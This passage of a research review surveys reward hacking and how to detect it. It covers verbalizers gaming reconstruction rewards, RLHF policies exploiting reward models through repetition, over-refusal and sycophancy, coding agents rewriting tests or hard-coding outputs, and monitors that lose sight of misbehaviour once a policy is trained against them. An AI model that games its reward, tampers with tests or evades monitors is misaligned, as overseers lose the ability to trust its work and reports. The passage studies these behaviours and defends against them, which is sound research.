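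Dingeto tried a related repair, rewarding a verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose, but a separate claim-by-claim audit showed no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) dropped the reconstruction reward. It trained a model to recover the source text from an activation, and rewarded the model when a second model could answer questions from the recovered text and when the names and numbers in that text matched the original's. The matching score also penalises missing names, so leaving them out doesn't help. After four rounds on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the question-answering score had risen from 0.458 to 0.608, but the share of outputs consisting largely of repeated phrases had risen from 0.6% to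 28.4%. With a larger model, Mistral-Small-24B, that share reached 55.5%. The matching score compares sets of names, so it doesn't penalise repeating a name. The same model judged the answers during training and in the final test, so the gain in the question-answering score is not independent evidence of better text.

### What a single guess leaves out

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction test instead. The standard reconstructor makes a single guess, and they show that such a guess can ignore information. Let $H$ be the activation and $u$ the guess, both of length 1, and let $\mu(z)$ be the average of all activations that lead to the text $z$. Expanding the square gives

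$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H-u\rVert^2\mid z\big]=2-2\,u\cdot\mu(z),$$

which is smallest when $u$ points in the same direction as $\mu(z)$. The lowest possible error is $2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$. A text that narrows down the possible activations without changing their average therefore earns nothing extra.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. With no text, the average activation is zero and the best possible error is 2. The text "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but right and left also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the reward is no higher than with no text. The text "right" lowers the error to 0.

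In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor removes noise from a blurred copy of the activation, $x_t=a_th+b_t\varepsilon$, with the text as a hint. Suppose the true direction is right, $(1,0)$, the activation and the noise have equal weight ($a_t^2=b_t^2=\tfrac12$), and the blurred copy is $(0.5,0.5)$, which makes right and up equally likely. Without a text, the best estimate is about $(0.30,0.30)$, with a squared error of 0.58. The hint "horizontal" rules out up, so the best estimate moves to $(0.61,0)$ and the error falls to 0.15. The hint now helps because the blurred copy provides the missing information that right is more likely than left.

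The verbalizer's reward adds up the error in predicting the noise across many noise levels:

$$R_{\text{flow}}(h,z)=-\frac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\,\lVert\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\rVert^2\,d\lambda,$$

where $\lambda=\log(a^2/b^2)$ runs from almost pure noise to an almost clean activation. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the text, this is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the text. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" earns about $\log 2$ more than an empty text, which is the value of halving the possibilities. The image generators and robots described earlier could earn a good denoising score by producing something easy to denoise, at the expense of variety. A verbalizer can't do that, because the activation is fixed and only the hint changes.

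| Target model | Reward | Source properties identified | Claims without support | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single guess | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Single guess | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Single guess | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
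| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims and writing defects on all three models, although at least 60% of claims still lacked support. The explanations were about as useful as before. The two methods' average scores across three tasks (identifying properties of the source, choosing the right continuation and predicting the model's behaviour) differed by less than 1.5 percentage points on every model.

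The four-direction argument explains why Flow-NLA should reward more information, but the measured information stayed about the same. Instead, the number of false claims fell, which the argument doesn't address. This may have happened because rewarding partial information reduces the benefit of guessing a specific name, or because the new reward moved the verbalizer less far from its warm start. Comparing the two methods at the same KL divergence from the warm start would help separate these explanations.

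Flow-NLA measures information better but offers no more protection against codes. If the verbalizer wrote "vertical" in place of "horizontal" and the reconstructor learned this substitution, the reward would be the same. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may still favour unsupported wording. They considered adding supervision from the source text but expect it would bias explanations away from what the activation contains. The fact check carries the same risk.

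### Reward hacking or an objective that never asked for truth

Whether these results count as reward hacking depends on the true objective and on whether training began with a warm start. Lek and colleagues' results are a success if the objective is text from which a reader can learn something about the activation, since useful information rose with the reward, but the same runs show hacking if the objective is true claims. Runs without a warm start show hacking by almost any standard, because the score rose while the explanations became unreadable.

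Under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, the base policy here is the warm-started verbalizer. In the normal Qwen2.5-7B run, the share of plausible claims fell from that verbalizer's 21% to 7.6%. The definition also requires the score to correlate with truth, and Anthropic's deletion experiment suggests that it may, though only weakly and for a different model. The run that started with false summaries does not qualify as reward hacking, because its few true claims became slightly more common. Its explanations were bad because the objective did not require them to be true and the warm start had not taught the verbalizer to make true claims.

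An experimenter can distinguish these cases by measuring the explanations' truth and their reconstruction score at the same checkpoints, starting with the warm start. If truth falls as the score rises, the optimisation is doing harm. If truth stays flat, as in Anthropic's runs, the objective is missing something. Scoring the same explanations with an independent reconstructor provides a separate test. If the score rises only with the co-trained reconstructor, the verbalizer and that reconstructor are developing a private code. The independent reconstructor has to be kept out of the reward, or the verbalizer will learn to exploit it too.

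The reconstruction score is also a poor monitor for individual lies. Dingeto changed true words in explanations to false ones, each time choosing the change that gave the highest score, and this removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a lie. A simple classifier that read the activation directly still detected the lies with an AUC of 0.95 on a small target model that Dingeto had specially trained to keep those words easy to read from its activations. Its AUC on the ordinary version of the model was 0.51, close to guessing.

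All these tests concern claims about the source text. Auditors most want claims about what the target model is *doing*, which are harder to check. Šekrst and Geld give the example of an activation explained as responding to words like "sorry" and showing the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about words may be enough to identify the activation, so the part about the decision could be false without affecting the score.

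They propose testing such claims by intervention, using a technique from Anthropic's experiments. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave even ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the verbalizer's explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often. They interpret this as evidence that the explanation had captured the model's belief about the reward.

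Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might instead represent the instructions in the prompt, or a tendency towards even numbers, and that the same change would probably have the same effect in each case. Asking the altered model for a number that would lose reward could distinguish at least two of these possibilities. A changed belief about the reward should lead it to choose an even number, whereas a simple push towards odd numbers would still produce an odd one.

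## Outlier scores on language-model outputs, as detector and as training penalty

A common way to train a chatbot is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on example conversations. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer $x$ a number $r(x)$. The predicted probability that people prefer $x$ to another answer $x'$ is

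$$P(x\succ x')=\sigma\big(r(x)-r(x')\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

so an answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons. In the last stage, the language model trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the fine-tuned version.

The reward model is learned, and the policy can exploit its mistakes. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) report in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that answers usually improve early in a long run, but the policy later starts to repeat itself or refuse harmless requests while its reward stays high. If the reward model's internal representations of such answers are also unusual, an anomaly score could find them without anyone judging their quality.

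### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) posed an early version of this problem for simulated controllers in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. In one task, a policy drives a car that has to merge onto a motorway. The true objective includes short journeys for everyone, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and left it there, which kept the many cars on the motorway moving fast. The change was sudden, so the behaviour of smaller networks gave little warning of it.

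Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a detection task, Polynomaly. The detector receives a trusted policy with acceptable performance and must classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic without access to its true reward. One author labelled the policies by their true rewards and left out the ambiguous ones. The simplest detectors run the unknown policy and measure, at regular steps, how far its action probabilities are from those of the trusted policy in the same state. The table gives the AUC for the average of these distances and for their range, using one of the two distance measures tested.

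| Task and fault in the proxy | Problematic policies | AUC, average distance | AUC, range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, lane changes penalised too little | 7 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging, speed measured on part of the road | 9 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 7 of 23 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Epidemic control, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

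Neither detector worked on every task, and the sets are small. The epidemic task has only 42 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so ordering one more pair correctly raises the AUC by 0.024. Measuring distance from a trusted policy can also flag improvements, because the trusted policy is only acceptable and a better policy will differ from it too.

Pan and colleagues suggested adding a detector to the training objective. They warned that the policy would then optimise against it, so the detector would have to withstand deliberate attack. They did not try this.

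### Hacked answers as outliers in InfoRM

Miao and colleagues looked for outliers among single answers. Their reward model, InfoRM, addresses a common cause of hacking, which is that reward models learn features that merely accompany good answers, such as length. InfoRM passes each answer through an information bottleneck. An encoder turns the answer $x$ into a mean and a spread for each of 128 or 256 numbers, and draws a random code $s$ from that distribution. A small decoder then computes the reward from $s$ alone. For a preferred answer $x^w$ and a rejected answer $x^l$, training maximises

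$$\log\sigma\big(r(x^w)-r(x^l)\big)-\beta\sum_{x\in\{x^w,x^l\}}D\big(p(s\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The first term favours correct predictions of people's choices. The second penalises codes that differ from plain Gaussian noise, so the encoder keeps information about an answer only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The constant $\beta$, usually 0.1, sets the trade-off between the two terms.

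To define normal answers, Miao and colleagues computed codes for answers from the fine-tuned model, before any reinforcement learning. If these codes have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the Mahalanobis distance of a new code is

$$D_M(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures distance from the mean in standard deviations and allows for correlations. Suppose a code has two uncorrelated numbers with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The code $(2,0)$ is at a distance of 2, and $(0,1)$ is at 10. The second code is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, but it is far more unusual because the second number hardly varies among normal answers.

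Miao and colleagues trained policies from four language models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and examined their answers to prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled an answer as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution or strayed far from the question. The hacked answers were much farther out than the policy's other answers, which overlapped with those of the fine-tuned model. The paper plots these distances but gives no error rate for a detector. The labels cover only these three kinds of bad answer, so a fluent, relevant but false answer would count as normal.

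Outliers matched the hacked answers in the reward model with a bottleneck, but not reliably in an ordinary one. The choice of distance also mattered, since hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily when Miao and colleagues used Euclidean distance in InfoRM's codes.

For Gaussian codes of $d$ numbers, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. In the two-number example, the chance that a normal code lies beyond distance $D$ is $e^{-D^2/2}$, which is 14% for the first code and about $2\times10^{-22}$ for the second. Miao and colleagues flag an answer when this chance is below 1%, which in this example means a distance above 3.03. Their detection statistic, the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), is the share of answers flagged. When a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, its MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

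### The same distance as a penalty

Miao and colleagues then put the distance into the reward, which became

$$r(x)-\gamma D_M(s),$$

with $\gamma$ usually 0.1. They justify this as a form of pessimism. Suppose the reward is linear, $r=\theta^\top s$, and the comparisons narrow $\theta$ down to a region around the estimate $\hat\theta$, given by $(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\hat\theta)\le B$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest reward that any $\theta$ in this region gives to $s$ is

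$$\hat\theta^\top s-\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s}.$$

The last term becomes the distance penalty when $s$ is measured from $\mu$. The penalty grows with distance because the comparisons contain less information about the reward of unusual answers. The argument assumes that the reward is linear and that the training answers are distributed like those of the fine-tuned model. InfoRM's decoder is not linear, and its training comparisons came from Anthropic's public datasets, so the result motivates the penalty but doesn't guarantee that it works.

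The next table shows the effect of the penalty alone. GPT-4 compared answers from policies trained on InfoRM with and without the penalty. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model | Helpfulness prompts: penalty won | Penalty lost | Harmlessness prompts: penalty won | Penalty lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2% | 24.2% | 39.2% | 16.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8% | 20.8% | 43.6% | 17.9% |
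| Mistral-7B | 31.5% | 19.4% | 42.0% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% | 28.1% | 34.8% | 19.6% |

The penalty helped most on the harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some decline late in training. The full method also beat an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. On Llama2-7B, it won 66.3% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and lost 9.6%.

The penalty may still push already normal answers in the wrong direction. With 128 Gaussian numbers in the code, a typical normal answer is about 11.3 from the mean, and MOP flags answers beyond about 13.0, but the penalty keeps shrinking right down to the mean. Moving from a typical distance to the centre would add $0.1\times11.3=1.13$ points, which is the reward advantage of an answer that people would prefer 76% of the time. Almost no normal answer is near the centre, but MOP would not flag an answer there because it flags only those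 that are too far out. There is no sign in the win rates that the policies exploited this, and starting the penalty at 13.0 would remove the incentive.

A deeper limit is that InfoRM computes both the reward and the distance from $s$. If the encoder gives a bad answer the same code as a good one, both answers get the same reward and the same distance, so no threshold on the distance can separate them.

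### Training a detector on exploits

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) detects reward hacking using examples of exploits instead of distance from normal answers. The method first trains two networks against a frozen reward model. The Hacker is a language model trained to get high rewards. The Auditor reads the reward model's activations just before the final score and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine. The Hacker's reward also increases with $A$, so it has to find exploits that the current Auditor misses, and the Auditor keeps training on the exploits the Hacker finds.

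The Auditor's genuine examples are answers that people preferred, checked against a measure of quality for each task. For exploits, Beigi and colleagues select Hacker answers by the score

$$S=(1-C)\,G.$$

$G$ is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ compares two directions in the reward model's activations, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and one from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. $C$ is 1 when the directions are the same. A high $S$ therefore means that the Hacker's answer got a very high reward by changing something other than what made people choose the preferred answer.

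Beigi and colleagues compared 500 genuine answers with 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85. The average rewards were 0.91 and 0.89, so the reward barely distinguished the two groups. The Auditor's average probabilities were 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. GPT-4, judging the text alone, gave 0.78 and 0.34.

The genuine answers came from a dataset and the exploits from the Hacker, so the Auditor may partly have learned to recognise an answer's source. If it had learned only this, it would have suppressed nearly everything a new policy wrote, and the results of the next stage suggest that this didn't happen.

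In that stage, a new policy trains on the reward $r\,A^\gamma$ with the Auditor frozen. With $\gamma=2$, an average genuine answer from the comparison above gets a reward of $0.91\times0.89^2\approx0.72$, while an average exploit gets $0.89\times0.21^2\approx0.04$. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three models tested.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Length of summaries (tokens) | Gamed code | Held-out code tests passed |
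|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| InfoRM (2024 version, no distance penalty) | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

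A separate benchmark measures sycophancy, defined here as giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. GPT-4 labelled code as gamed if the code hard-coded outputs or tampered with the tests. The Auditor did better than retraining the reward model on the Hacker's exploits, so its advantage doesn't come only from the extra data.

The Auditor's accuracy in detecting exploits depends on which answers it receives. On high-reward code answers, its two error rates were 5.6% and 5.2%, which would imply an AUC of at least 0.89. Elsewhere, Beigi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.84 for code, so the two tests must have used different answers. Auditors trained on sycophancy detected length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62.

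### A shortcut score from ordinary sentences

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) built their score without examples of hacked code. They trained small language models on programming problems and gave them permission to rewrite the tests that checked their solutions. They counted an attempt as hacking if it rewrote the tests, which is easy to verify. The models tried this from the start, but their solutions still failed the rewritten tests. The models then went back to honest solutions, earned little reward, and returned to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. On easier problems, where honest solutions earned more, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking.

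The score comes from 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than coding. In each pair, one sentence describes a plan to exploit a measure and the other describes a plan to serve its purpose. For example, a support worker might plan to close tickets without fixing anything, or to fix the underlying problem. Wu and Tang averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs to get a shortcut direction $d$, and kept 20 pairs for validation. An attempt with activations $h$ gets the score $h\cdot d$. The score separated hacking attempts from others with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions for verbosity, formality and code style. Directions for deception and for awareness of being tested tracked hacking less closely than $d$ did.

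They then used the score to change the rewards. Each attempt's score becomes $z$, the number of standard deviations above the average for its group of attempts, and every attempt with $z>0$ has its reward changed to

$$r'=r\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big).$$

Wu and Tang say they read $h$ at the last token of the prompt. Doing so would give every attempt at the same problem the same score, so they presumably read $h$ after the attempt.

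For any positive $z$, $\sigma(z)$ is above 0.5, so at the paper's setting of $\alpha=2$ the factor in brackets is negative. At $z=1$, the penalty reduces the reward for a successful hack from 3.5 points to $-1.6$. A legitimate solution with a slightly above-average outlier score also loses its whole reward. At $\alpha=1$, a hack with positive $z$ can keep up to half its reward, or 1.75 points, which is more than the 0.5 points for a program that runs but fails the tests. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate was 84.0% at $\alpha=1$ and 24.9% at $\alpha=2$, with little change at higher values.

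| Training with permission to rewrite tests | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacking | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty from the shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

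Wu and Tang did not allow the policies to rewrite the tests when measuring the solving rates, so hacking could not inflate the rates. Policies that were never allowed to rewrite tests during training solved 15.2% and 6.8%. Wu and Tang acknowledge that withholding permission is also a simpler remedy than any of these penalties.

Some hacking may have survived because the penalty compares attempts only with others in the same group. When every attempt in a group hacks, those with below-average scores keep their full reward.

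### A monitor prepared before hacking appears

The shortcut direction gives one number per attempt. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a monitor that scores each token, and they built it before the model had learned to hack. Their base model, GPT-OSS-20B, exploited flaws in a test program on only 5 of 1,995 coding problems. A publicly released version trained further on such problems exploited them on about half.

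Ustaomeroglu and Qu prepared the monitor without using anything the later version wrote. Claude Sonnet 5, a separate language model, wrote 1,035 artificial transcripts. In 534 the writer uses an exploit, in 247 it considers one and rejects it, and in 254 it never mentions one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran these transcripts through the base model and recorded its activations. They then trained a small network to compress the activations so far into 128 numbers, to predict the next set of 128, and to mark the tokens where the writer commits to an exploit.

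They tested the frozen monitor on 553 answers from the later version. Fixed rules labelled 278 as hacked by searching the final code for known exploits. The monitor flagged all 278 and 14 of the other 275. Ten of those 14 contained hacking-related passages in their reasoning. The monitor's AUC for single tokens was 0.995, but that figure deserves less weight than the whole-answer results, because Claude Sonnet 5 also labelled the reasoning passages and the test left out those in which the model merely considered an exploit. The fixed rules used to label whole answers did not depend on Claude.

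Ustaomeroglu and Qu also trained a version of the network without hacking labels and grouped its states into clusters. On average, the states moved towards clusters associated with hacking before the first token labelled as hacking. This shift also appeared when they used only the 205 answers with at least 400 tokens before that point. But the earlier text sometimes already discussed an exploit, so part of the shift may reflect open deliberation. They did not test this version as a monitor, so it is unknown how often it would give advance warning for a single answer.

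They then repeated the training that had produced the hacking, this time using the labelled monitor to reduce the rewards. Flagged tokens received a penalty, and heavily flagged answers lost their reward for passing the tests. Hacking stayed near zero in three runs, each twice as long as the original, and the policies solved more new problems honestly than those trained without the monitor. Penalties from a simple linear probe trained on the same transcripts worked about as well.

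### Whether the scores still detect hacking after training

These penalties reduced the hacking that the researchers measured, but a developer also needs to know whether the score still works as a monitor after training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu note that, in some experiments, training against a monitor has made misbehaviour harder to see. A developer could test for this directly by collecting bad answers from the finished policy, labelling them without using the score, and measuring how many the score detects.

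| Score used in training | Independent evidence about the finished policy | Test of the score as a detector afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance in InfoRM | GPT-4's comparisons and hacking labels | None reported |
| Auditor's probability | Sycophancy benchmark, answer length, GPT-4's labels for gamed code, held-out tests | None reported |
| Shortcut score | Count of rewritten tests, solving rate without permission to rewrite | None reported |
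| Token-level monitor | Fixed rules for exploit code, held-out problems | Yes, on hacked answers from an earlier model |

Pan and colleagues are missing from the table because they never trained a policy against their detectors.

Miao and colleagues report that MOP stayed low when they used the distance penalty. This is weak evidence that hacking fell, because the penalty lowers the distance directly. GPT-4's labels are better evidence. GPT-4 labeled fewer answers as hacked, but nobody measured whether the remaining hacked answers were still outliers.

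Beigi and colleagues argue that their Auditor can safely stay frozen because it has already faced a Hacker that was trying to evade it, but their results leave room for doubt. Without the Auditor, 56.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's code answers were gamed. If the Auditor missed about 5% of those, the missed exploits would make up about 3% of all answers, yet 18.4% were gamed after training with it. Either the exploits it misses became more common, in which case it would no longer work as a monitor, or the reduced reward was not enough to eliminate exploits it does detect, in which case it still would. Scoring the remaining exploits with the Auditor would show which explanation is right.

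Wu and Tang could run the same test on the quarter of Phi-4-mini's attempts that still hacked. They found that reinforcement learning leaves the shortcut direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original, but they measured this in models trained without the penalty, where training did not reward changing the shortcut scores.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu retested their monitor by running the old labelled answers through the newly trained models. The result depended on how they had used the monitor in training. When it had only changed the rewards, it still detected nearly all the hacked answers and kept more of its accuracy than the linear probe did. When they had instead added its score to the training loss as a direct penalty, the original monitor no longer flagged known hacked answers after 720 steps.

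Even the good result comes from answers that an earlier model wrote, so it does not show whether the monitor would detect a new hack that the trained policy had learned. The fixed rules look for three known exploits, so they could also miss new ones. In a separate experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the monitor to adjust the later version's activations while it wrote. This reduced detected exploits from 24 of 64 answers to none, but at some settings a language-model judge still found answers with hard-coded outputs, including one that passed the recorded tests.

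A developer can also leave the score out of the reward and use it to decide when to stop training. Miao and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on an ordinary reward model and used MOP to choose the stopping point. On both datasets they tested, GPT-4 rated the resulting policy above one trained to the end and above one trained with a KL penalty. The distances used to compute MOP came from InfoRM, which played no part in the policy's reward, so training did not directly reward the policy for lowering them.

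## Filtering with a learned score: molecule design and the guarantees of selection

Miao and colleagues used a score from outside the reward to decide when to stop training. Researchers in drug design had proposed a similar rule in 2019. They use generators to propose new molecules, and a search algorithm steers the generators towards molecules that score well on a learned predictor. Some predictors estimate whether a molecule will be active against a disease-related protein, and others how easy it will be to make. Most of these scores are not anomaly scores, but the measurements are useful because chemists have tried similar scores both as rewards and as filters on finished candidates, and have checked the results with predictors that the search never used.

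### Control scores

A search that maximises one predictor's score may find active molecules, or it may find molecules that only this predictor scores too highly. To tell the two apart, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, trained three predictors for each of three proteins (EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2). They split each protein's data into halves with the same proportion of active molecules. They trained the optimised predictor, whose score was the reward, on one half. They trained the "model control" on the same half with a different random seed, and the "data control" on the other half.

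Each predictor was a random forest of 100 decision trees that vote on whether a molecule is active, and its score is the share that vote yes. If the search finds molecules that really are active, all three scores should rise together. If the model control lags, the search has probably exploited quirks of one forest. If only the data control lags, it has exploited quirks of one half of the data.

They ran three search algorithms ten times on each protein. One mutates and recombines molecules, another retrains a text generator on its own best outputs, and the third searches a neural network's compressed representations of molecules. In every case, the optimised score rose above both controls, and the data control sometimes fell while the optimised score was still rising. Many high-scoring molecules were also chemically poor. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary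 of the experiments, mentions reactive groups, nitrogen–fluorine bonds and long chains that nobody could make.

Renz and colleagues advised stopping the search when the control scores stop rising. However, the data control uses half of the data, which leaves the optimised predictor less to learn from.

### A gap that existed before the search

A gap between the predictors' scores after optimisation means little if they already disagreed beforehand. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, checked for earlier disagreement by holding out a tenth of each dataset and training the three predictors on the rest. They then scored the held-out molecules and close variants of them. Among the molecules with the highest optimised scores, the data control score differed from the optimised score by about 0.3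 on average. On EGFR, molecules with optimised scores of 0.5 to 0.6 had data control scores below 0.2, although no search was involved.

The datasets were small. The EGFR data contained 842 molecules, of which 40 were active, so each predictor learned from about 18 active molecules. Two forests trained on different sets of 18 active molecules will often disagree about which new molecules look active.

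Langevin and colleagues then worked out what control scores to expect from a search that exploits nothing. Let $P_t(s)$ be the distribution of optimised scores $s$ at step $t$ of the search, and let $P(c\mid s)$ be the distribution of control scores $c$ among held-out molecules with optimised score $s$. The expected distribution of control scores is

$$P_t(c)=\sum_s P(c\mid s)\,P_t(s).$$

The control scores in the reproduced experiments never fell below the range this formula predicts. But the test seems lenient, because it compares average scores with a range wide enough to hold 95% of individual molecules. The average could fall a long way before leaving that range.

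In a second, more direct test, Langevin and colleagues built two tasks on which the predictors agreed before the search. For JAK2, they used 200 trees and required every final branch to cover at least three molecules, so that no tree could make a rule for a single molecule. For another protein, ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves. On both tasks, the three scores rose together with no major gap. But the searches also started from the held-out molecules instead of a random sample from a large database, so the better starting point may explain part of the improvement.

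This reply is a better defence of the search algorithms than of the predictors. A chemist who only filtered existing molecules with the original EGFR predictor would have seen the same gap, because the highest of many noisy scores are partly due to luck. To find out how much damage a search has done, researchers need to compare the control scores of the molecules it found with those of held-out molecules that have equally high optimised scores.

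Even when the predictors agreed, the molecules could be poor. On ALDH1, the text generator produced molecules with repeated tetrazole rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, which Langevin and colleagues describe as highly unlike drugs. All three predictors used the same kind of input, a list of 1,024 entries recording which small fragments a molecule contains, so they could miss the same problems even when they trained on different molecules.

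### Filtering for synthesis and optimising for it

A molecule has to be made before it can be tested. In *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, Gao and Coley (2020) used ASKCOS, a program that plans routes to a molecule from commercially available chemicals, to check whether generated molecules could be made. They counted a molecule as makeable if the program found a route. They ran three generators on 14 objectives from a standard benchmark and checked the 100 best molecules from each run.

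They also multiplied the objective by one of two quick estimates of how easy a molecule is to make. SA_Score relies on how often a molecule's fragments occur in databases, so it resembles a score of normality. SCScore comes from a network trained on chemical reactions. The table gives results for the harder objectives, with generators that started from ChEMBL, a public database of molecules with known biological activity. The AUC measures how well each estimate separates makeable from unmakeable molecules in existing databases.

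| Estimate in the objective | AUC of the estimate | Makeable molecules in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.2% |
| SCScore | 0.61 | 55.4% |
| SA_Score | 0.87 | 80.2% |

In ChEMBL, 68.3% of molecules were makeable. Optimising for other properties cut the rate by more than half, and adding SA_Score raised it above ChEMBL's. The objective did not include ASKCOS, so the improvement is good evidence that a score based largely on familiar fragments can work as part of a reward. Even SCScore helped, although counting the characters in a molecule's written formula separated the two groups better than it did (AUC 0.69).

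The generator's optimisation target determined whether a filter could have done the same job. Without optimisation, makeable molecules were about as common in the generators' output as in their training data, so a filter would have discarded relatively few. After optimisation, none of the top 100 molecules for some tasks were makeable, and filtering them would have returned nothing.

Adding a synthesizability estimate to the objective lowered the best molecule's score on the original objective by more than 0.2 on some tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. But a high score is of no use if the molecule cannot be made. When Gao and Coley compared only the best makeable molecules, the search that included the estimate did better in some cases. They suggest that chemists who need only a few molecules first optimise without the estimate and filter the results. If the best makeable molecules are clearly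 worse than the best unmakeable ones, they suggest repeating the search with SA_Score in the objective.

Gao and Coley used quick estimates because planning a synthesis route can take minutes of computing time. Guo and Schwaller (2024), in *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models*, put the route planner AiZynthFinder directly into the objective. They used Saturn, a generator that needs unusually few evaluations, to find molecules with good docking scores, which are computed estimates of how tightly a molecule binds to a protein.

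When Guo and Schwaller optimised the docking score alone, Saturn produced heavy, greasy molecules that they call "not meaningful". They then combined docking, drug-likeness, SA score and whether the planner found a route. In runs of 1,000 evaluations, the planner found routes for 91% of the hits, compared with 65% for the best earlier method, which had used 400,000 evaluations. The comparison is uneven, because the new runs averaged only four distinct hits each, while the 65% is for the earlier method's top 100. When the objective included only docking and the planner's result, the number of distinct hits rose to 49 and the planner found routes for 84% of them, but average drug-likeness fell from 0.70 to 0.36.

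The planner supplied both the reward and the test, so these results show that the planner's output was successfully optimised. Guo and Schwaller stress that a planned route does not guarantee that a molecule can be made. They cite a project in which the supplier could make 58 of the 70 molecules ordered from a make-on-demand catalogue.

### Newer tests with learned predictors

In *Automated patent extraction powers generative modeling in focused chemical spaces* (Subramanian, Greenman and colleagues, 2023), optimisation worked when the score was an exact formula for similarity to a known cancer drug. It was much harder when the score came from a neural network that predicted which light a molecule absorbs, because reinforcement learning found molecules that the network wrongly scored highly.

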